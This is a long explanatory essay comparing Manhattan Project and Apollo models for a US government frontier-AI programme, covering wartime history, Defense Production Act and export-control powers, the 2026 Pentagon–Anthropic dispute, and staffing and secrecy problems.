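# Whole-of-society and security-only models for government-led frontier technology programmes

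## What the two models are and where the debate began

A government-led frontier technology programme is a large, state-funded effort to build something at the limit of current engineering, sooner than ordinary research grants or the market would. The United States has run two famous ones. The Manhattan Project made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, in secret and under the Army. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, in public and under a civilian agency, NASA. Since 2024, people who want the US government to lead development of the most advanced AI have argued over which of the two it should copy.

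Both names have many connotations, so it helps to ask the same five questions about any such programme: who directs it, who may know about it, who does the work, what its goal is, and who receives the results.

In the security-only model, defence or intelligence bodies direct the programme in secret for security purposes. Civilians may work in it but do not direct it, and the results go to the state first. In the whole-of-society model, a civilian body leads the programme, and universities, firms and other agencies take part. The work is largely public, and the government intends the results to serve civilian as well as military users. These are ideal types, and real programmes mix them.

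### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The US Army Corps of Engineers took charge of building the atomic bomb in 1942. General Leslie Groves ran the project from that September until a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over at the start of 1947. The aim was to build a usable weapon before Germany did. The project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Most did not know what they were helping to make, and few were soldiers. The University of California operated the Los Alamos laboratory, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific director. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

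Apollo began publicly in May 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. His aim was largely for the world to see the United States beat the Soviet Union. NASA made the first landing in July 1969 and the last in December 1972. The programme cost about $25 billion in the dollars of the time and employed some 400,000 people at its height, most of them working for contractors. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance computer, and Boeing, North American Aviation and Grumman built rocket stages and spacecraft. The military was also involved. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general, managed Apollo inside NASA from 1964 to 1969, and most of the astronauts were serving or former military pilots.

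The two programmes were about the same size relative to the economy. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put each at roughly 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. Based on the totals above, that percentage fits the peak years better than the average.

| Question | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
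|---|---|---|
| Who directs it? | The US Army, under a general | NASA, a civilian agency |
| Who may know about it? | Cleared people only, most of them knowing just their own task | The public, who watched on live television; some technical details stayed restricted |
| Who does the work? | Universities, industrial firms, the Army | Universities, industrial firms, NASA's own centres |
| What is its goal? | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | A crewed Moon landing before 1970 |
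| Who receives the results? | The military first, civilian nuclear power later | NASA and science, with guidance and rocket technology useful to civilian and military users |

The two models differ in how a programme is commanded and how secret it is. Having a general involved does not distinguish them, and neither does having civilians involved, since universities and firms did most of the work in both programmes.

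### An industry that already exists

The AI debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To make one, a company trains it on very large amounts of data, adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training also takes computing capacity, or compute. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Much of the argument about secrecy concerns the weights because, unlike a data centre, they can be sent out of the building over a network. The state usually protects such information through classification, which legally restricts it to people the state has cleared to see it.

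Private companies currently hold the model weights and most of the know-how. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank that favours a national-security programme, observed in an early 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, that a handful of large companies such as Google and OpenAI had produced most of the world's foundation models, the large general models on which others build. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, started from the same fact and the lack of oversight to study what a US government takeover would need to be safe. Little had changed by September 2026, when Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, described the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as single individuals deciding whether to release models that might eventually harm millions.

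Groves and NASA did not have to deal with an existing commercial market, since there was none for atomic bombs in 1942 or Moon landings in 1961. A government that wanted to lead frontier AI would have to hire, merge or take over firms that already have customers, investors and employees who know the methods. This would be harder for a security-only programme, which would have to make secret what many people already know.

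### The 2024 recommendation

The idea formally reached Congress on 19 November 2024 through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and added the much more demanding condition that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

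The report proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defence give AI supplies top priority in national production. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The general reasoning, set out in the chapter on emerging technologies, is that whichever country gets ahead in technologies that reward the first mover will tip the balance of power and collect the economic gains far into the century. In the same chapter, the commissioners judged that the United States already led in AI models and total compute.

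The Commission's recommendation left most of the five questions unanswered. Companies would do the work and the goal would be AGI, but the Commission did not say who would command the programme or mention secrecy. It used the Manhattan Project's name but left out both of the features that had made that project a security-only programme, so readers relied on their own idea of what the name implied.

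The Commission can only advise, and according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a trade-law bulletin on the 2024 report, the government often does not act on its proposals. By 2026 the Commission was emphasising other concerns. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights", and the AI measures highlighted in Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language news story *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) concern security checks on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and limits on chip exports. The phrase from the earlier proposal nonetheless stayed in use. Gibbons recounts that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" by February 2025.

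### The case for a security project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest argument for such a project in 2024, before the Commission's report. In *IV. The Project*, part of his book-length online essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He offered this mainly as a forecast, and said he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry. He made an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, because he thought start-ups could not handle it.

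His first concern is theft. A rival that copies the weights gets for nothing what took the leader years of work and, on his forecast, trillions of dollars. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, he added that the methods matter as much as the weights, and estimated that stealing the key algorithmic advances would be worth at least a tenfold increase in compute to China. He cited two signs of weak defences. Google DeepMind had placed itself at level 0 on a security scale where level 4 gives a developer some chance against the most capable states, and a Chinese national had been arrested over AI code stolen from Google. He thought companies could fix the easy faults themselves, but that only a government could subject staff to intense vetting, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres like military bases. For this last claim he relied on an unnamed security expert, who thought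 that even after a crash effort by the companies, China could probably still take the weights if it made that its first priority. Other advocates have made stronger claims. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) states that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab.

Aschenbrenner answered the complaint that security slows research by arguing that a country working at 90 per cent of full speed keeps most of its lead if it protects its secrets, while a country working at full speed keeps none if it leaks everything. The case for security looks this clear because he compared total leakage with none. If both countries leaked some of their secrets, the choice would be closer, though it might still favour security.

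He next argued that the lead could be decisive. He expected superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thought an advantage of months might settle a war. He also thought a longer lead would be safer, because a country one or two years ahead would have time to stop and examine a worrying test result, unlike a country only one or two months ahead.

Misuse is the remaining danger. Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards, so terrorists or a rogue state could use the model to design weapons of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner concluded that somebody must enforce a nonproliferation regime, as states do for nuclear weapons, and that companies cannot. He also argued that democracies do not let chief executives command nuclear arsenals, and that the constitutional checks on armies have lasted for centuries, whereas the special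 governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".

He had in mind something less drastic than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. He thought outright nationalisation was possible but expected something closer to the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, with Congress involved. Civilian uses would come once the danger had passed, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. SCSP was more specific about command. In its memo, it called for several parallel programmes, including a computing cluster on a military base, with a general in charge and the president's AI adviser overseeing the work. That arrangement is security-only in purpose and daily command.

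### The reply from Chessen and Martell

Matt Chessen and Craig Martell published the best-known answer to the Commission on 22 April 2025. Chessen is a former US diplomat who worked on the politics of AGI at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argued that if the government launches a national AGI project, it should follow the model of the Apollo programme, but they did not argue that the government should stay out. Their argument has four premises.

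1. AI is a general-purpose technology. Its value lies in a great many uses, and leading in one of them, defence included, will not be enough.
2. Secrecy destroys trust. People adopt technology they trust, and a secret, militarised and centralised programme would concentrate power and feed suspicion.
3. Diffusion decides national power. Here they follow Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, for whom a country's technological strength depends mainly on how well it spreads a technology through its economy and society.
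4. A militarised project provokes a race, and the United States might not win it.

Both sides agree that the technology is general-purpose. SCSP called AGI the next general-purpose technology in the same memo that proposed putting a general in charge, and Aschenbrenner granted that superintelligence would have civilian uses, as nuclear physics did. Apollo is an odd symbol for a broad programme, because it too had a single target. The programme that Chessen and Martell sketched is much wider than Apollo was, covering AI education, advisory offices for small businesses modelled on agricultural extension services, health care, a national data infrastructure, new nuclear power, safety research, and diplomacy with China. They borrowed mostly Apollo's civilian leadership and openness.

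They supported the trust premise with the history of nuclear power, which by their count caused 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years but still lost public support. They attributed this loss to nuclear power's association with weapons and to fear of invisible radiation. The example therefore supports a warning about military associations better than one about secrecy.

The diffusion premise is a strong reason to get finished models into schools, clinics and small firms, but a weaker reason to open up their development, since companies already sell wide access to models whose weights they keep private. Chessen and Martell partly concede this. They expected training a single model to cost as much as $100 billion by 2027, called such models critical national assets, and wanted them guarded against theft. But they also thought any attempt to restrict AGI knowledge would probably fail,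 because the underlying methods had been spreading around the world since 2017.

As for the race, they pointed out that China planned to build 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding five times as much generating capacity each year as the United States. These figures show that China could keep up in a building contest, but not whether a military label on the American project would start one. Aschenbrenner also thought that China might outbuild the United States, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that a country at risk of being outbuilt should protect its secrets.

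The two sides disagree most about timing. Chessen and Martell called it dangerous and misguided to see AGI as a "wonder weapon" that confers a decisive advantage simply by existing. If they are right, AGI's benefits arrive over years, as people learn to use it, and a government that gives up public trust and wide adoption to be first by a few months loses more than it gains. If Aschenbrenner is right, those months could decide who is left to enjoy the benefits, which would justify slower diffusion for a while.

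## Who gives the orders, who pays and who does the work

The months of lead that Aschenbrenner describes matter only if a government can set up the project needed to gain them. The Army and NASA each set up a project of this kind by putting a small command in charge of a very large contracted workforce. Both found willing firms, but in February 2026 one of the leading AI companies refused the Pentagon's terms.

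### The Army's chain of command

President Franklin Roosevelt confined decisions about the atomic bomb to a handful of people, including the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, and two civilian science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. From September 1942 a Military Policy Committee oversaw the work. Bush chaired it, Conant was his alternate, and the other members were a general and an admiral. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, answered to that committee. He oversaw the Manhattan Engineer District, the Corps of Engineers unit that gave the project its name, and the district supervised the contractors. Civilian scientists therefore had more say in policy than a pure security-only programme would give them, but the orders to build, buy and hire went out through Groves.

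The Corps mostly did construction. The district handled land, industrial contracts, power, water and security, and built whole towns at three sites in under two years, according to *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay by the Army general Jake Kwon and the scholar Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Kwon and Jensen think the Army's contribution was to create the conditions in which scientists could work. The spending figures support this. Of the money spent to the end of 1945, about $1.2 billion went to Oak Ridge and about $390 million to Hanford. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, received about $74 million, or 4 per cent. When employment peaked in mid-1944, most of the workforce were construction workers (about 84,500) or plant operators (about 40,500).

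Groves also needed materials that every other war programme wanted. A priority rating decided which customer a factory served first, and the bomb project's rating was too low. Two days after taking charge, Groves asked Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, to sign a letter letting him use AAA, the highest rating, whenever a lower one failed to get him what he needed. Nelson refused, but signed after Groves said he would have to advise the president to abandon the project because the Board would not cooperate. Copper was so scarce that the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets.

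A wartime law let the Army negotiate contracts without competitive bids. Nobody knew what a plutonium plant would cost because nobody had built one, so the usual contract was cost-plus-fixed-fee, under which the government repays the contractor's costs and adds an agreed sum. Tennessee Eastman, the Kodak subsidiary at Oak Ridge, earned $22,500 a month plus an amount for each set of separation machines it ran. DuPont was reluctant to take on Hanford because the work was dangerous and outside its experience, and because senators in the 1930s had accused the company of profiteering from the First World War. It agreed to a fee of one dollar, which government auditors later cut to 66 cents because the company finished early. It also gave up any patents, but it made the government promise to cover its losses if something went wrong.

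The government owned these plants and the companies ran them. Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate, points out in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* that this arrangement was common during the war and that Roosevelt used it instead of nationalising Detroit's manufacturers. The government paid for the factory and guaranteed to buy the output, while the company kept its managers and methods.

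The University of California handled payroll, purchasing and staff appointments at Los Alamos, although most of its officials did not know what the laboratory was for. Oppenheimer answered to General Groves. The original plan was to commission the scientists as Army officers, and Oppenheimer was willing to become one. But Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists he badly wanted, objected that science would suffer under military rank. Groves needed people who could do the physics, even in wartime, so in February 1943 he agreed to keep the laboratory civilian until the final, dangerous stage of the work. The Army never converted it to a military laboratory, even then.

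### NASA headquarters, its centres and its contractors

Apollo's chain of command ran from James Webb, NASA's administrator, to George Mueller, who took over the Office of Manned Space Flight in 1963, and then to three field centres. Huntsville in Alabama was responsible for the rockets, Houston for spacecraft and crews, and the Florida centre for launches. The centres had strong directors and were used to independence, so Mueller had all three report to him. Phillips, Apollo's manager, then created five offices at headquarters, for subjects such as testing and reliability, and each centre set up the same five. An engineer responsible for reliability in Huntsville had a direct counterpart in Washington, so bad news could reach Phillips without first going through a centre director.

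Congress funded all this through public annual budgets, and NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966. According to NASA's own histories, 80 to 90 per cent of the agency's budget went to contractors and universities. Between 1960 and 1965, the number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 to 376,700, while NASA's civil service grew from about 10,000 to 36,000. This left around ten outside workers for every government employee, and the government staff spent much of their time specifying, inspecting and testing other people's work. NASA, like the Army, began with cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts because nobody could estimate what the machines would cost. It later moved many of them to incentive contracts, which tied part of the fee to cost, schedule and performance.

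NASA contracted universities to work on Apollo and also funded them more broadly. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the first major Apollo contract, for guidance and navigation, in August 1961 without a competition. Webb also started a Sustaining University Program, which over the 1960s spent roughly $200 million on research grants, laboratory buildings and stipends for several thousand doctoral students. Little of this spending was necessary for a Moon landing. Webb wanted universities to become stronger and to help their regions. This program is the part of NASA's work that comes closest to what Chessen and Martell mean by a whole-of-society programme.

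Apollo relied on compulsory powers as well as goodwill. In April 1962 Kennedy gave it the highest national priority under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders for national defence ahead of private ones. NASA, a civilian agency, then had much the same claim on the country's factories that Groves had pressed Nelson to give the Manhattan Project. A programme can therefore have civilian leadership and still use compulsory powers, but much of the AI debate treats who leads a programme and whether it uses compulsion as a single question.

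### What a government can make an AI company do

The simplest way for a government to direct a company's work is to pay for it. A purchase contract can require almost anything the company agrees to, including secrecy, security standards and delivery of a working model to military servers. But the company can decline to sign, and the government's leverage depends on how much the company needs the sale. A defence contract may be a small part of revenue for a frontier AI company with a large commercial business.

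Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, a company that receives a rated order must generally accept it and fill it ahead of other business, even if it would rather serve another customer first. Orders rated DX take priority over those rated DO, and both take priority over ordinary commercial orders. The Pentagon places about 300,000 DO orders a year and reserves DX for a short list of programmes approved by the defence secretary or deputy secretary. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wanted AI supplies to have a DX rating. A company that obeys a rated order has a legal defence if another customer sues over the delay. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, though the maximum fine is only $10,000.

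The Act's limits matter more for AI than they did for steel. Its priority power excludes contracts of employment, so the government cannot use it to make a researcher work. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may also reject a rated order if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. If the Pentagon placed a DX order for a model without its maker's usual restrictions, it would argue that this was the company's ordinary product with some contract terms removed. The company would answer that the restrictions were among its regular terms or, if the order required retraining, that it had never made such a model. The retraining argument seems stronger, since retraining means producing something new.

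Other parts of the Act let the government offer loans and purchase guarantees to expand production, and let it demand information from industry. President Joe Biden used the information power in a 2023 executive order that made companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act no longer includes a general power to take property. The 1950 version did, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it.

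Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a technology leaves the country. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can therefore stop a company from selling a model abroad or letting foreign staff work on it, but it cannot make the company hand the model over or train a better one, except as a condition of a licence.

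Ownership is the most far-reaching option, but even a large shareholding need not give the government command. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of nearly 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, with Intel's agreement and without a seat on its board. Forcing owners to sell would take an act of Congress and, under the Constitution, fair compensation. The arguments for and against forced sales are largely about political power. Pham proposes an arrangement short of a takeover, an industry-led AGI consortium modelled on SEMATECH. Fourteen US chip firms formed SEMATECH in the 1980s and split its budget of about $200 million a year equally with the Pentagon. Its members set the research agenda, and its charter barred it from selling chips. Pham's consortium would arrange power, shared computing and safety research, and likewise could not develop an AGI product of its own. This arrangement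 would suit a whole-of-society programme much better than a race to build one model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used, or threatened to use, almost all of these levers against a single company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

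That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that the law on surveillance was written before AI made its current uses possible. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered Pentagon officials to write the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

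Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone affiliated with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. As Judge Rita Lin later observed, the two threats were hard to reconcile, since using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while applying the label meant treating it as a danger.

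Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The Pentagon formally confirmed the supply chain label on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said the two sides were "very close".

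Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. But the evidence before Lin indicated that once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or its prime contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The restrictions existed only as written terms. This weakens the argument about sabotage, but it does not answer Hegseth's other objection, that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

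Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote in that ruling that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing, and misused a law that Congress wrote in response to sabotage by adversaries. That law did not allow a ban on all business between Anthropic and defence contractors. Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from another company.

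The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was considering a label imposed under a separate 2018 law on supply chain security. In April it refused to suspend the label during the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court management of military AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude so that it could not do authorised military work. That fear concerns how Anthropic might build its next model, so it is not rebutted by the fact that the company cannot reach the deployed model.

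Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. It warned that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

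The boycott put much more pressure on Anthropic than the loss of the Pentagon agreement. That agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions. A government that may only stop buying has modest power over a company of this size. If it may also order the company's other customers to leave, it has close to the power of an owner without paying the shareholders anything.

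While the lawsuits went on, the government responded to Anthropic's refusal by finding other suppliers. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The fact sheet covers a memorandum, signed by Trump in June, that orders agencies to bring in models quickly from several vendors and to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval. The memorandum also calls for high-security computing centres and a reserve of outside experts. With several suppliers on the same network, the Pentagon does not have to compel any one of them, and a supplier has little leverage if it refuses.

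The government used export controls the same month. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June. The order's legal basis is uncertain because a foreigner who queries a model on an American server does not receive the software. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority.

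Michael now treats the episode as a precedent. In October the White House launched an AI task force to identify new threats and protect the US lead. *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, identifies it as the Super Intelligence Force. Michael is a vice chair, responsible for relations with the AI companies and for how they report incidents. In an interview that month he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic refused to withdraw a compromised model in June and was under export controls within two hours. He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. Anthropic's account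 of June differs from his. The company complained that the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser describes a 24-hour scramble and says it remains unclear whether any third party checked the evidence.

This falls well short of a chain of command like Groves's. Michael can credibly threaten to stop a product, because the government has done it once, but he has no authority to tell a company's engineers what to build next.

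### What a defence-run project would have to acquire

To build frontier models itself, the Pentagon would need chips, electricity, the existing model weights and the people who know how to improve them. A DX rating under the Defense Production Act would give it priority for Nvidia's processors but would not increase the supply. TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, where the Act has no force. The fastest source would be chips already running in American data centres. Those belong to cloud companies, so the government would have to rent them at market prices or use a rated order to displace existing customers, including hospitals, banks and the AI companies themselves.

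Electricity is slower to arrange. Pham reports that new AI data centres wait up to seven years for a grid connection in some areas, and that a single campus can need a gigawatt or more. The CSIS paper suggests that the Army could speed up contracting and call up Reserve and National Guard units for short construction projects. It also notes that the Department of Energy already sees Oak Ridge as a site for AI data centres. Using federal land avoids some local obstacles, and a DX rating would bring transformers sooner, but neither adds generating capacity.

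A national AI project would probably cost more than any of the earlier programmes. Pham cites an estimate that AI data centres worldwide will need $5.2 trillion by 2030, very roughly a trillion dollars a year. Chessen and Martell put the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at $100 billion a year. One national project would need only part of the worldwide total, but the comparison suggests why nearly every proposal leaves most of the spending to private investors. Even the CSIS paper on the Army predicts that AI will need a larger network of firms and fewer secluded scientists than the atomic bomb did, because the basic mathematics is already public.

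The staff are more important to acquire than the model weights, but the law gives the government the least power over them. The weights seem easier to acquire, since a company can copy them in an afternoon. The Pentagon already runs commercial models on its own systems under contract, and a supplier in Anthropic's position could not switch them off. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that a deployed Claude model is static and can be updated only by training a replacement. A government with the weights but nobody to train a successor would have the best model in the world for perhaps a few months. Weights lose their value as soon as a rival trains something better, whereas Groves's Manhattan Project plants kept theirs for decades.

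Some of those people would refuse. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief at the D.C. Circuit in support of Anthropic, a direct competitor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the brief among the case documents. Signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job, and the eight agreements in May suggest that most companies can keep working with the military. How many people refuse would also depend on events. Most of the Los Alamos scientists believed they were racing Nazi Germany, but when it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had no bomb, only Joseph Rotblat left on grounds of conscience.

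A larger group might want to join but be barred because they are not citizens. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied the backgrounds of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at US institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The National Foundation for American Policy, which studies immigration, found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of the 43 leading US AI start-ups, and that international students made up about 70 per cent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields. The place of a first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, and many of these researchers have since become citizens, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude a considerable part of the field.

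US security clearances broadly follow that rule. A 1995 executive order makes only citizens eligible for a full clearance. Agencies that need a rare skill can grant a non-citizen limited access, but only to information below Top Secret that the United States could share with that person's country. In effect, this excludes Chinese citizens who work on model weights. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and a new citizen with close family in China may still face a long investigation. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 briefly imposed a similar restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff.

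Groves had the same problem and more freedom to deal with it. Refugees from Europe, among them Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, held some of the most important posts in the project, and some had become citizens only recently. His counterintelligence officers distrusted Oppenheimer because he had communist friends and relatives. In July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him without delay, whatever information they had about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". As head of the programme, Groves could decide for himself which security risks to accept. A modern project director would work under standing clearance rules, with separate investigators and adjudicators, and would need Congress or the president to change those rules to have similar discretion.

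If the government took over an AI company by law, it would owe the owners fair market value, which reflects what buyers expect the company's future models to earn. A takeover would therefore become more expensive as the forecast that the company was about to build superintelligence became more convincing. The government also needs some of the owners for other reasons. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and Microsoft came out of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring with about 27 per cent of that company. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar have also invested in Anthropic, and the Pentagon examines foreign ownership, among other things, before it clears a company for secret work. The joint venture that Aschenbrenner expected would avoid most of these claims by leaving the shareholders in place, but its staff would still need security clearances.

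## What secrecy protects and what it costs

Everyone on a secret AI project would need a security clearance, but a clearance alone does not entitle a person to read a secret document. The reader must also have a "need to know", meaning that their task requires the information.

### How a laboratory keeps secrets

Under an executive order that President Barack Obama signed in 2009, US officials classify information by the harm its release could do: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Staff in a laboratory that handles classified information leave their phones outside, use computers with no internet connection, lock papers in approved safes and ask a reviewer before they publish anything. Compartmentalisation also separates cleared staff from one another. An engineer who prepares a model's training data might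 hold a Top Secret clearance and still be unable to enter the room where colleagues design its architecture.

Groves enforced compartmentalisation strictly in the Manhattan Project. Operators at Oak Ridge adjusted dials for months without knowing that they were separating uranium. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer won an exception and held a weekly colloquium where the scientists could hear about the whole design, because people working on one part kept needing results from another. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because people who each held half of an idea could not compare what they knew. Szilard had quarrelled with Groves throughout the war, and his figure is a guess, but the need for Oppenheimer's colloquium suggests that compartmentalisation did slow the work.

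Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further, making all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government decides to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, with no government money, would be bound by the Act. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had written from interviews and unclassified material. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

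No such rule covers AI. A company that discovers a training method with its own money holds a trade secret. The government cannot classify that method unless it gains control of it, for example through a contract. Congress could extend the nuclear rule to AI, but when it made that rule in 1946, the government had employed or contracted nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb. An AI rule broad enough to cover the important methods would classify the work of thousands of graduate students who have never dealt with the government.

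### What the spies saved the Soviet Union

The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept the bomb hidden from the public and from Germany, but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who had become a British citizen, came to Los Alamos with the British team in August 1944 and worked in the theoretical division. In June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions. Theodore Hall, an American who joined the laboratory at 18, independently began telling Soviet officials about the same design in late 1944. Soviet scientists could therefore check one spy's account against another's.

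Compartmentalisation did little to stop Fuchs or Hall, since their jobs required much of the information they passed to the Soviet Union. Vetting might have stopped Fuchs, but Groves's officers accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable. US codebreakers identified him from Soviet cables in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial might have revealed that the United States could read those cables.

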